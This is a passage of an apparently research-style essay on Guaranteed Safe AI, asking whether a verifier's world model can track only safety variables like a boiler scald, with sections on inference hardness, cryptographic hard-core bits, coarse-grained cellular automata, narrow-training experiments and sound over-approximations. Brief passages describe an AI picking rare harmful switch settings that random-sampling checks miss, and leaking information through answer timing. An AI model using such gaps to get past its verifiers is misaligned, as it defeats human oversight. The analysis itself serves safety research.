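The verifier can often avoid the exact calculation by running the model many times. In each run, a computer draws a value for every variable, causes before effects, and records whether harm occurs. If harm has probability p, the share of 10,000 runs that end in harm has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / 10,000)

which is at most 0.005. Ten thousand runs would therefore usually give P(F) to within 0.01, even for the formula with 100 variables. The number of variables does not appear in the expression for the error.

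The boiler's owners need more runs than this because they tolerate a yearly risk of only one in a million. If they simulate about three million years without a scald, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below their limit. Simulating that many years is feasible if each run is short.

Sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero, as a test for solutions would require. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, discuss this problem for methods with a fixed relative error, such as 10% of the true probability. These methods need a finite number of runs only if the probability is above zero, and finding out whether it is above zero is NP-hard. But the owners have no reason to care whether the risk of a scald is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or zero. For a specification with a reasonable tolerance, Cooper's result is therefore much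 less of an obstacle than it first appears.

Each run still uses the full model. To simulate a scald, the computer has to draw a tap temperature, a valve state and a location for the child, so it needs the tables for all three. Sampling saves computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of variables in the model or how much its builders have to learn.

Sampling also works less well once the verifier must account for observations. Suppose it must estimate the risk of a scald given last month's sensor record of twenty yes-or-no readings. The simple method is to discard every run that doesn't reproduce the record. If each reading was equally likely to be yes or no, only about one run in a million will match, and most likely none of the ten thousand will. This happens even with a completely ordinary record, because any particular long record is improbable.

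Better methods make more use of each run, but none can be fast for every network. Huggins reports that Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a probability given some observations is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is absolute or relative. Using random numbers doesn't help unless a standard belief in complexity theory is false.

A small construction shows why. Take any formula with variables x₁ to xₙ and add a coin, d. Let G be true in two situations: when d is heads and the formula is true, or when d is tails and every x is true. If the formula has k solutions, G is true for k assignments with heads and exactly one with tails, so

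P(heads | G is true) = k / (k + 1)

This probability is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least one half otherwise, so an estimate with an error of at most 0.2 would reveal whether a solution exists. According to *Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook section, estimating such a probability is NP-hard for any permitted absolute error below 0.5. If an error of 0.5 is allowed, no computation is needed, because the answer "one half" is always close enough.

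The construction needs only one observed variable, G, but it relies on tables full of zeros and ones. The hardness result in Dagum and Luby (1997), *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, also concerns networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such extremes, they found a provably efficient sampling method. Its efficiency depends on the factor by which a variable's parents can multiply the probability of any of its values. If a storm raises the chance of a train delay from 0.1 to 0.6, that factor is 6. The method is efficient as long as the largest factor in the network isn't enormous compared with the network's size. For an "and" node the factor is infinite, because the probability of "true" is 0 in some rows and 1 in another.

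Huggins concludes that determinism makes the calculation hard. This matters for AI safety because engineers design digital equipment to be deterministic. A model of weather, trains and children contains a lot of real chance, which helps the sampler, but a model of a computer program consists largely of deterministic nodes like F. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the part of the world in which an AI acts most directly, though some programs may still be easy to analyse.

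The problem also becomes hard again if the verifier has to search for the worst action. For example, an AI might set 100 switches and cause harm exactly when their positions solve a formula. Checking any one setting is quick. But if only one setting is harmful, ten thousand random trials will almost certainly miss it, and finding it may require solving the formula. A low average risk across settings then doesn't show that the AI is safe, because the AI does not choose its settings at random.

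A verifier that checks only the setting the AI has just proposed avoids this search. A verifier that certifies a policy in advance may still need it, because it has to determine whether any situation would lead the policy to a harmful setting. Greenblatt's software flaw is a similar case, since an attacker needs only one input that works.

### One bit as hard to guess as the whole input

Cryptography offers a case where predicting one yes-or-no variable is as hard as working out everything behind it. It starts from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because a computer can multiply them quickly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them.

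Let x be a secret string of n zeros and ones, and f a one-way function. An observer sees f(x) and a second string p, also of length n, which anyone may choose. The observer has to predict a single bit:

B(x, p) = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + … + xₙpₙ (mod 2)

The string p selects some positions in the secret x, and B is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. If x is 1011 and p is 0110, p selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so B is 1.

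Goldreich and Levin (1989) proved in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions* that guessing B noticeably better than chance is as hard as recovering x from f(x), up to a moderate difference in running time. Cryptographers call such a bit a hard-core predicate.

The proof is easy for a guesser that is always right. When p = 1000, B is the first bit of x, so the guesser's answer reveals that bit. Setting p to 0100, 0010 and 0001 reveals the other three. In general, n questions recover all of x, so predicting B perfectly for every p cannot be much easier than recovering x.

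If the guesser is wrong for 10% of the strings p, asking about 1000 directly is risky, because that string may be among the 10%. We can instead ask about a random p, then about p with its first bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. Each question is about a random string, so both answers are correct at least 80% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random strings and taking a majority vote soon gives the first bit with near certainty, and the same method works for the other bits. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 3* calculates how many repetitions are enough.

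The majority vote works as long as the guesser is right more than three-quarters of the time, but the theorem also covers a guesser that is right only slightly more than half the time. Goldreich and Levin's algorithm for this case builds candidates for the secret from left to right. In each round it extends every remaining candidate by one bit and drops those that match the guesser's answers too poorly. They proved that only a limited number of candidates can match well, so the list stays short. Finally, the algorithm computes f for each full-length candidate to find the right one.

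The first section asked whether anyone who could predict scalds could use that ability to predict the world. Here, anyone who could predict B could use that ability to find x, the secret behind it. Suppose a device contains x, the AI sends it a string p, and harm occurs if B is 1. A world model that contains f(x) may have all the information needed to determine x, but no feasible calculation would turn that information into a useful forecast of harm. Wentworth's argument from distance doesn't address this problem, because it concerns how much information arrives, and here the information has arrived but is hard to use.

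However, the proof uses a predictor that answers for many different strings p. If the device accepted only one string, its builders could store the single bit that goes with it. Some bits are also easy to guess. Goldreich and Levin point out that a one-way function may scramble only a small part of its input and copy the rest unchanged, so an observer can read most of the secret input. The theorem shows that a designer can construct a hard-to-predict bit for every one-way function, but it gives no reason to think that injuries or water temperatures are like that bit.

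### Simple rules at a coarser scale

Physicists, however, have found systems that seem hopeless to predict in detail but have features that are easy to predict. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that change together in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who classified these rules, conjectured that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no way to find the state after a million steps in substantially fewer than a million steps of computation.

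Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for shortcuts that answer less detailed questions. They divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a map P that turns each block into one coarse cell. They then look for a simpler rule that the coarse cells follow. If f is the original rule and g the coarse one, every three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃ must satisfy

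P(fᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

where fᴺ means N steps of the original rule. Running the detailed system and then blurring the result has to give the same answer as blurring first and running the coarse rule for one step. The match must be exact for every starting row, so this is a strict version of merging states.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells into blocks of three, and treat each block as a coarse cell that is black only if all three of its cells are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. So after 1,000 coarse steps (3,000 original ones), a coarse cell is black if and only if it and the 1,000 coarse cells on either side were all black at the start. We can check this from the starting row without simulating any steps.

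This is direct evidence that a model need not include everything that affects a system's future. Under rule 146, changing a small detail of the starting row can cause differences that spread without limit. But if the change doesn't alter the coarse cells at the start, none of those differences ever affects them.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, adds a simple traffic model, rule 184, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. When the road's cells are grouped in pairs, each coarse cell shows only whether its piece of road contains no cars, one or two, and the coarse cells follow a rule of their own.

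Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's classes. The number is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule counts even if the coarse version saves very little. For example, one coarse version of rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, uses blocks of six cells and merges just two of the 64 possible blocks. Another follows rule 0, which turns everything white in one step. In this version, a coarse cell is black only for the sequence white-black-white-black-white, which rule 110 never generates, so the cell can be black only at the start. *Prediction* (2010), a later discussion of the work, describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable in this way, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call its prediction by rule 0 trivial.

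Such a trivial prediction might be enough for a safety engineer. If the forbidden event were the pattern white-black-white-black-white, the verifier could prove that it never occurs after the start, without predicting anything else about a system capable of any computation. But the system's owners choose the forbidden event, and they may choose one that can occur. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try many maps and keep those that worked, whereas a verifier has to work with the specification it is given. Being able to predict blocks of three black cells does not help it determine whether one particular cell will be black in a million steps.

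It is also unclear how often a system whose behaviour has been proved irreducible has an interesting simple version. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld did reduce a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton to a rule under which four kinds of coarse cell never change. But the automaton's designers had left part of its rule table blank, and the reduction worked when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to stay the same.

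They also argue that nearly all automata have simple versions at a large enough scale. The table of what happens to large blocks is enormous, but the short original rule generates all of it, so the table must be full of regularities. Their numerical tests support this argument, but they could not prove it. Even if they are right, the scale at which an automaton becomes simple may be too coarse for the specification, much as statistics for a whole town may be too coarse for a question about one bath. They left systems that involve chance for later work.

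The 2004 search for which two-colour rules simplify to which others stopped at blocks of four, because the number of possible maps P grows so fast with block size. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) covered all block sizes up to seven on a laptop and found 56 new simplifications. But 32 of these lead to rules 0 and 255, which turn every cell the same colour in one step, and none of the 56 required blocks of seven. Neither search found a simpler two-colour version of 16 of the rules, and nobody knows how to prove that they have none at any block size.

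### From hard problems to particular tasks

The results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby imply that, if the usual beliefs in complexity theory are correct, no method can quickly compute the probability of a single variable in every possible world model. A defender of the restriction claim therefore can't argue that the answer must be quick to compute just because the specification mentions only one variable.

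These results don't imply that the safety variables of any given task are hard to compute. The boiler network in the previous section has ten nodes, so a laptop could check every combination of their values almost instantly. A critic who thinks a task is computationally hard has to show that its situations can contain hard problems, as software and encrypted messages can. Such problems rarely arise by accident in plumbing, but people construct them deliberately, and a capable AI could too.

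Song and Grochow's own search shows that a particular case can be far easier than the worst case. For blocks of seven there are 2¹²⁸ possible maps P, but their program covered all of them by abandoning each partial map as soon as it broke the rule. When they searched for a simplification of rule 29 to rule 51, trying the blocks in one order took 1.35 million comparisons, another order took 241,000, and one that happened to start with a different block took only 60. For rules 162 and 170, with blocks of six, one order took 916 million comparisons and another took 500,000. No order was best for every pair of rules, and Song and Grochow had no general way to tell in advance which one to use.

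## Does the comparison with predicting text hold?

A model that computes its answers quickly may still have needed an enormous amount of training to get them right. Greenblatt's comparison with text prediction is about how much training a model needs. He held that a next-token predictor for only lower-case scientific papers would be just as hard to build as a general one.

The example makes the task easier in two ways, and each matches a limit in the restriction claim. The model can ignore capitals, so it has less to get right about each text, much as a safety specification covers only a few variables. It also has to predict only scientific papers, which narrows the range of texts much as a short list of permitted outputs narrows the range of situations.

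### Ignoring capitals

Information theory gives an exact account of how much of a text remains without its capitals. The entropy H of a text is the average uncertainty about it, in bits, that even the best possible predictor has. If X is the text and f(X) is its lower-case version, then

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X given f(X))

The last term is the uncertainty left about the full text once you know the lower-case version, so it covers only the positions of the capitals. The identity holds for any f that depends on X alone, because X then determines f(X), and learning X amounts to learning f(X) and then the rest.

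Suppose a text contains 1 bit of uncertainty per character, and capitalization accounts for 0.05 bits of that. The lower-case version then keeps 0.95 bits per character, or 95% of the uncertainty.

A matching rule for probabilities shows how to turn a lower-case predictor into a full one:

P(X) = P(f(X)) × P(X given f(X))

The lower-case predictor supplies the first factor, so its builders only have to add a program that restores capitals. A crude one could capitalise the first word of each sentence and every name on a list. Even if it added 0.10 bits per character, twice the unavoidable 0.05, the combined predictor would average 1.05 bits per character, compared with 1.00 for the best possible one. Greenblatt is therefore right about the capitals, since anyone who can predict lower-case text can predict text with capitals with little extra work, which was not true of the table of scald probabilities.

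But the result depends on f. Let f(X) instead be a single yes-or-no fact about the paper, such as whether it reports a patient's death. The identity still holds, but f(X) now has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and the last term contains the remaining 49,999 bits or more. A team that could perfectly predict reported deaths would still have to do nearly all the work of building a text predictor. Whether the water scalds a resident is also a single yes-or-no fact.

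A variable with little uncertainty can still take a lot of learning to predict. Whether a mathematical proof is valid is a single bit, and its entropy is zero given the proof, because the proof determines the answer. But a model that judges every proof correctly must have learned a large part of mathematics. Entropy doesn't measure that learning because it describes an ideal predictor with nothing more to learn and unlimited time to compute. The hard-core predicates of cryptography show that limits on computation alone can make a bit hard to predict.

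Data can also contain a lot of uncertainty but leave a predictor little to learn. A record of a million fair coin tosses contains a million bits of uncertainty, but the best predictor assigns heads a probability of one half every time. So the 95% figure does not prove that a lower-case predictor has to learn 95% as much as a general one. The better argument that it has to learn nearly as much is that restoring the capitals is easy.

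Neither the entropy argument nor the conversion argument settles how much a model must learn to predict a variable like the scald. A predictor of scalds could not be used to predict everything, but training a system on nearly everything first might still be the only practical way to build a good one. That depends on how training works, which researchers have studied in experiments.

### Learning only one subject

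Scientific papers share a style, but their subjects range from surgery to railway timetables, so predicting them still requires broad knowledge. Training on a single subject or skill is a harder test of Greenblatt's claim.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) describe a task they invented that a network fails to learn when trained on the target skill alone. (Tegmark also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.) Each example consists of 64 random bits and four switches, and each switch has its own set of four bits. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones in its set is odd. When all four are on, the answer depends on all sixteen bits together.

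The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone had learned it after two billion examples. One explanation they suggest is that a network first learns to solve the four small problems and then combines the answers, so it never has to find all sixteen relevant bits at once. Consistent with this, networks with only one layer for intermediate results learned the combined task less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly.

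In this experiment, a narrow skill clearly needed broader training. But the additional tasks were the components of that skill, and the training data contained nothing irrelevant to it. By analogy, a model that predicts scalds might need separate examples about valves and children, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs any about share prices. Michaud and colleagues also call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text.

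Michaud and colleagues then compared three ways to make a small language model that predicts only Python code. The first was to train it from scratch on Python. The second was distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate a larger general model's predictions. The third was to take a general model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), delete parts of it and train the rest on Python. For a given final size and amount of Python text, the cut-down general model did much better than the other two. They call this finding tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the general model, which someone else had already done.

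Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. The model's ability to predict Python therefore does not seem to be in a separate part that could be extracted. In the networks for the switch task, two combined skills were also often entangled, so cutting a network down to one skill left part of the other recoverable. A training penalty that favoured fewer connections separated the two skills.

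### General training as a starting point

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) directly compared general and specialised training. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by topic. They trained one model on all the text for a while, then made 16 copies and trained each on a single group. They varied how much general training each specialist had by changing when they made the copies.

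At 1.3 billion parameters, specialist models with no general training did much worse than a model trained on everything. About 40 billion tokens of general training, out of 120 to 360 billion in total, brought the specialists roughly level with that model. At 125 million parameters, however, the specialists did better without any general training.

These results depend partly on Seto and colleagues' decision to split the training budget among 16 specialists. With 360 billion tokens and no general phase, each specialist trained on only 22.5 billion. General training, unlike specialist training, helped all 16 at once. A team building a world model for one apartment block needs only one specialist. For a team with a single domain, Seto and colleagues advise training on that domain for as long as there is data.

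They also ran a small test with two invented telephone directories, each containing 80,000 random names and numbers. When the directories had no entries in common and the training budget was tight, the networks recalled the most if they trained on both directories together for the first 20% to 40% of the budget. No entry in one directory can help with an entry in the other, so the shared phase must have taught the networks something more general, perhaps the format of an entry. With twice the budget, networks that trained separately from the start also reached perfect recall, so broad training reduced the amount of training needed in this case but was not necessary.

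Seto and colleagues then tested larger specialists on text from five fields, including law, medicine and scientific preprints. On average, the specialists' perplexity was 9.33% lower than that of a general model with the same size and total training budget. (Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as the number of equally likely options, so lower is better.) The gain was among the largest for scientific preprints, the kind of text in Greenblatt's example. This result counts against "just as hard" if the phrase means that a model of a given size gains nothing from having to predict only such papers. But these specialists had first trained on 340 billion tokens of general text, so the result doesn't support the idea that a model could skip that stage.

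General text can also help for a reason unrelated to its content. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, describes billion-parameter models trained on general web text and then on 300 million tokens from one field (chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs). After about five passes through the specialised text, the models began to memorise it, and their predictions of new text from the same field got worse.

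The researchers then also mixed the specialised text into the general training, at 1% to 5% of the total. At 5%, the models went through it 33 times during general training and still memorised less later, because the general text had kept them from fitting it too closely. On proofs, a model trained this way did better than one with three times as many parameters that did not train on proofs until the end. Broad data was useful here because specialised data was scarce, as records of rare accidents would be. However, general text made up at least 95% of the first stage in every version, so the experiment did not test how a model would do with proofs alone.

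As Michaud and colleagues note, developers usually make a specialised language model by training a general one further. The results vary. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that further training on German medical text made a 7-billion-parameter model win about 3.5 times as often against a 24-billion-parameter general model. But in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the original on tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident.

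Neither compares its specialist with a model trained only on medicine. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small model trained only on 60,000 artificial examples of the engineering analysis of machine shafts. But it doesn't compare that model with a general one, and it leaves open whether training on one domain alone has any advantage over adapting a general model.

The benefit of starting from a general language model may also be smaller for data other than text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a survey of nine kinds of data, finds that systems built around language can often predict as well as specialised models. Where language alone is not enough, the successful systems tend to add back specialised components or outside tools. A boiler's world model has to represent much that is not naturally text, such as pressures and flow rates.

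### Leaving a subject out

Developers can also choose token by token what a model learns from. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this to improve two general models at mathematics. They trained a reference model on high-quality mathematical text. Then they trained the general models on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, but corrected them only on the 60% to 70% of tokens where their errors most exceeded those of the reference model. Compared with training on every token, this raised average accuracy on mathematical tests by 16.5 percentage points for the model with about a billion parameters and by 10.4 points for the one with 7 billion.

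So a model can get better at what its builders want when they stop correcting a third of its predictions. This seems to favour the restriction claim, since the builders no longer asked for accuracy on everything. But the models still read the tokens they weren't trained to predict as context, and both began with general training. Lin and colleagues reduced the number of predictions the models had to get right, but didn't show that the models could have managed with less general knowledge.

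More recently, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, selected tokens to try to produce models with knowledge of biology but not of medicine. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and the researchers either did not train the models to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank marker. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

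An ordinary model could match the accuracy of the largest model trained on filtered data on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing would, but their scores on biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not fall noticeably. The filter's effect on medical performance grew with model size.

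O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had already shown something similar for knowledge related to biological weapons, using larger models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. The models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still answer questions on these topics well if they received a passage that contained the answer, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to read and use a biology text.

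Neighbouring subjects are harder to separate. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, but the suppression also weakens knowledge of biology. Limiting the suppression to medical tokens reduces this side effect but makes the medical knowledge easier to restore by further training.

Filters like these did not damage the models' performance on everything else, as they would have if a model had to learn every subject to do well at any one. So a world model for bridges can probably leave out medicine.

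However, leaving one subject out is very different from learning only one. O'Brien and colleagues kept more than nine-tenths of their documents, whereas training a model only on biology would mean removing nearly all of them. Dependence between subjects can also be one-way, so a model may need some physics to learn medicine even if it can learn physics without medicine.

Text on one subject can also substitute for text on another. A model can learn grammar from recipes, court judgments or football reports, so if researchers removed only one of these at a time, they would conclude each time that the model could do without it. But a model trained without any text written in sentences would not learn grammar at all. We can therefore learn little from the filtering experiments about how much general text a specialist model needs.

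### When the answer is short

Most of these experiments require the model to predict text in detail, as both halves of Greenblatt's example do. Predicting a safety variable may be more like choosing a short answer from a fixed list. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tests models on relation extraction, the task of identifying how people or things in a text are related. Models with fewer than a billion parameters that were trained for this task rivalled the leading general models, which had no such training. A single small model for both general and literary texts scored only about two points lower than the specialist in each.

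*Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) compares Jev, a commercial model for choosing among a limited set of answers, with 19 general language models. Jev had the highest accuracy on two of the tests, but its results depended strongly on which abilities a task required. Both comparisons suggest that a specialized model can compete with much broader ones when the answers are short. But they compare finished systems, and a small specialized model may have had a lot of general training before it was specialized.

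A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes precise part of the difference between specialists and general models. A specialist loses nothing by treating two states of the world as the same if its own task never requires distinguishing them, but it will make avoidable errors on a task that does. A model with no avoidable error on an even mixture of tasks has none on any single task, so it must keep every distinction that at least one of them requires. The specialist's merging of states resembles that in Dean and Givan's algorithm. The theorem describes what a finished specialist can ignore, but it does not establish how much data or general training it takes to produce one.

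Greenblatt's comparison is convincing for safety variables that keep most of the world's detail. Suppose the owners of the apartment block demanded that the AI leave everything outside the building exactly as it would otherwise have been. The safety variable would then be the state of the whole outside world. This discards very little detail, just as removing capitals from text does, so a model that could predict in every situation whether the AI met the demand would be nearly a general predictor.

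The comparison is unproven for predicting scalds, an outcome that leaves out nearly all the detail. The conversion argument does not apply, and none of these experiments shows that a predictor of such an outcome has to learn as much as a general one. They do make it likely that some general training would help, especially since scalds are rare and there would be few records of them. Even so, the world model would not have to match the AI in every field, because a small specialist model can rival the leading general models at its own task, as in relation extraction.

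A more decisive experiment would test predictions of one rare outcome that many things can influence. Researchers would train some models only on narrow data about that outcome and others on broad data first, then compare how much training each group needed to reach the same accuracy. Work on models trained for an agent's task comes closer to this than the experiments on text do.

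## Does a cautious bound do the work of an accurate prediction?

Training a model to predict scalds may be expensive, but the defenders' main technical reply is that the verifier needs an upper limit on the risk that is never too low, rather than a prediction. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this as the difference between accuracy and exactness. If a model puts a temperature below 50 degrees and it turns out to be 31, the model is accurate but far from exact. Suppose the boiler's owners forbid tap water above 48 degrees. If a model puts the water at a certain setting between 35 and 46 degrees, the verifier can approve that setting without any more information.

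### Allowing more than can happen

This works only if the model is a sound over-approximation, which means that it allows every outcome the real system can produce, and perhaps others. Let F(x) be the set of states that the real system can move to from state x. Let α(x) be the model's coarse description of x, and G(a) the set of coarse states that the model allows after a. The model is sound if

for every x and every y in F(x), α(y) is in G(α(x))

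The coarse model must allow for whatever the real system does next. For Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse cellular automata, a similar condition had to hold as an exact equation. Here the coarse model may also allow for things the real system would never do, so many more simplifications qualify.

If the model is sound for one step, it is sound for any number of steps, because the coarse descriptions of a real sequence of events always form a sequence that the model allows. If every harmful state also has a harmful description, and no sequence in the model leads to harm, then no real sequence does. The reverse does not hold, because the model may allow harmful sequences that are impossible in reality.

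Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness more generally, using probabilities for each step and allowing one real state to fit several coarse descriptions. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI requires an over-approximation only "if feasible".

A model that allows everything is sound, but the verifier can't prove anything useful with it. The hard part is excluding harm while showing that the model excludes nothing that can really happen. Good forecasts don't show that nothing possible has been excluded. In a 2026 discussion of world models, the University of York notes that safety engineers have to consider what could happen when sensors degrade or rare conditions coincide, whereas learned world models are mainly good at statistical regularities. A learned model may give a rare accident a very low probability because its training data contained none.

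One could instead derive the model from the laws of physics and prove that it is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious and expect it to require immense computation. A critic who had attended the workshop where they drafted the paper called the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test the idea.

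### Leaving human behaviour open

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they add that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. This is close to Greenblatt's view, but they conclude that a world model can avoid predicting what people will do. It can use nondeterminism, listing what each person might do without giving probabilities. The verifier then has to check the specification for every combination of listed behaviours.

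In the bathroom, the child might be alone or not, and might pull her hand away quickly, slowly or never. Assume that water at 48 degrees or below never scalds anyone in this building. Then, whatever the child does,

P(scald) ≤ P(water exceeds 48 degrees)

If tests of the boiler and valve show that the probability on the right is at most one in two million per year, the risk is within the owners' limit of one in a million. The verifier needs no information about storms, trains or telephones, even though all of them affect the true risk. The mediation objection's third premise was about what an accurate prediction requires, so it doesn't apply to this bound.

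But people can also affect the right-hand side, for example by removing the mixing valve. If the list of behaviours includes this, the tests have to cover a bathroom with no valve. If it doesn't, the builders are still predicting that no resident will remove the valve, and the guarantee depends on that prediction.

Builders who know a little about people can use a set of probabilities. In the formal version of the proposal, the world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the verifier can use the worst of them. Suppose a child is alone in somewhere between 1% and 20% of baths, and the water is too hot in at most one bath in 100,000. If the two are independent, the chance of both in one bath is at most 0.2 × 0.00001, or one in 500,000. If they may be related, the bound is only one in 100,000. So the builders get the tighter bound only if they know something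 about how the two are related.

A bound that allows for any human behaviour fails when harm depends on how people respond to the AI. Suppose an AI writes emails, and the specification forbids any that lead a reader to send money to a fraudster. If readers might do anything, any email might lead one of them to send money, so the verifier can't approve any email. The builders would have to rule out some responses, which requires knowledge of psychology.

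A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested assuming only that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits, which is a very weak assumption about psychology. The post had already proposed making the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. The commenter acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for N and that the AI could also convey information through how long it takes to answer. Keeping messages that short would also rule out most of what people want from a system that writes, since even twenty bits only allow a choice among about a million messages.

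### Eighty decibels

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie report an example from Dalrymple (known online as davidad). He suggested that someone who doesn't understand music deeply can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound level stays below 80 decibels. He used the example to argue that people can write an adequate safety specification without solving the whole problem of human values. It also illustrates what a world model can leave out, such as which notes an AI composer will write and whether anyone will like them.

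The model does have to bound how loud the loudspeaker can get. Suppose engineers find that it never exceeds 78 decibels at two metres, whatever signal it receives. In the open air, halving the distance to a small loudspeaker adds about 6 decibels, so someone one metre away could hear 84 decibels. The sound stays within the 80-decibel limit only beyond about 1.6 metres. A second loudspeaker playing the same signal can add up to 6 decibels more. The model therefore needs to cover the equipment, the room, where people's ears might be, and whether the AI could turn up the amplifier or switch on another loudspeaker.

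These facts are much easier to find out than which melody comes next, and they hold for every melody. Someone also had to study ears to find a safe level, but the model contains only the result of that research.

The example works because the harm depends on a physical quantity with a simple upper limit. If the loudspeaker falsely announces a fire, people may be hurt rushing to the exits, and a limit on loudness doesn't prevent that. To cover such injuries, a specification needs a model that represents what the words mean to the people who hear them. Dalrymple was optimistic only about specifications that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation his plan would have to simulate.

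### The cost in precision

Exact merging does not allow a modeller to combine state A, where the risk of harm is 0.001 per step, with state B, where it is 0.05. A cautious modeller can merge them anyway and record that the risk is somewhere between those two numbers. Over ten steps, the risk is then at least

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

and at most

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

These limits are correct however the system moves between A and B. If the specification allows a risk of 0.5, the verifier can approve the system without knowing which state it is in. If the specification allows only 0.2, the verifier can't approve the system, even if the system never leaves A. Over a hundred steps, the range widens to 0.10 to 0.99, so it gives almost no information about the risk.

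For the flats whose mixing valves never change, no cautious model that leaves out the valve can give a narrower range, because the valve's condition greatly affects the risk. The ten-week risk is about 0.01 in a flat with a sound valve and about 0.40 in a flat with one that sticks.

In other cases, the range is wide because the model allows sequences that can't happen. Suppose that B is always followed by A. The merged model still allows ten steps in B. A model that separates the two states allows at most five, so the highest possible risk falls to

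1 − (0.999 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.23

A specification that allows 0.25 now passes. The modeller only had to add one distinction and one fact about the order of events, without having to find out how often the system enters B.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the same idea to viruses. It argues that guaranteeing a virus can't infect people requires much less than simulating an entire human body, which critics had said was necessary to predict whether a virus is dangerous. One would check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it can't infect anyone, and one doesn't need to model the rest of the body.

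This check would require much less calculation than simulating a body, but according to the post, it is an illustration and is too hard for current methods. It would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which must enter cells to work. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many useful products it would reject.

### Adding detail where a proof fails

A modeller rarely knows in advance which distinctions a proof will need. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the search for them in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), a method for verifying programs and circuits. It works as follows:

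1. The tool builds a coarse model that is sound.
2. It searches the model for a sequence that violates the specification. If there is none, the real system is safe.
3. If it finds one, it checks whether the real system could follow that sequence. If so, it has found a real fault.
4. If not, the violation is false. The tool adds enough detail to remove it and returns to the second step.

Suppose a boiler's controller has 20 yes-or-no variables, which gives it about a million possible states. The heater must never be on while the tank is empty. The controller drains the tank only when a lock-out is set. Setting the lock-out turns the heater off and keeps it off until the controller releases the lock-out, which it does only when the tank is full. At the start, the heater is off and the tank is full.

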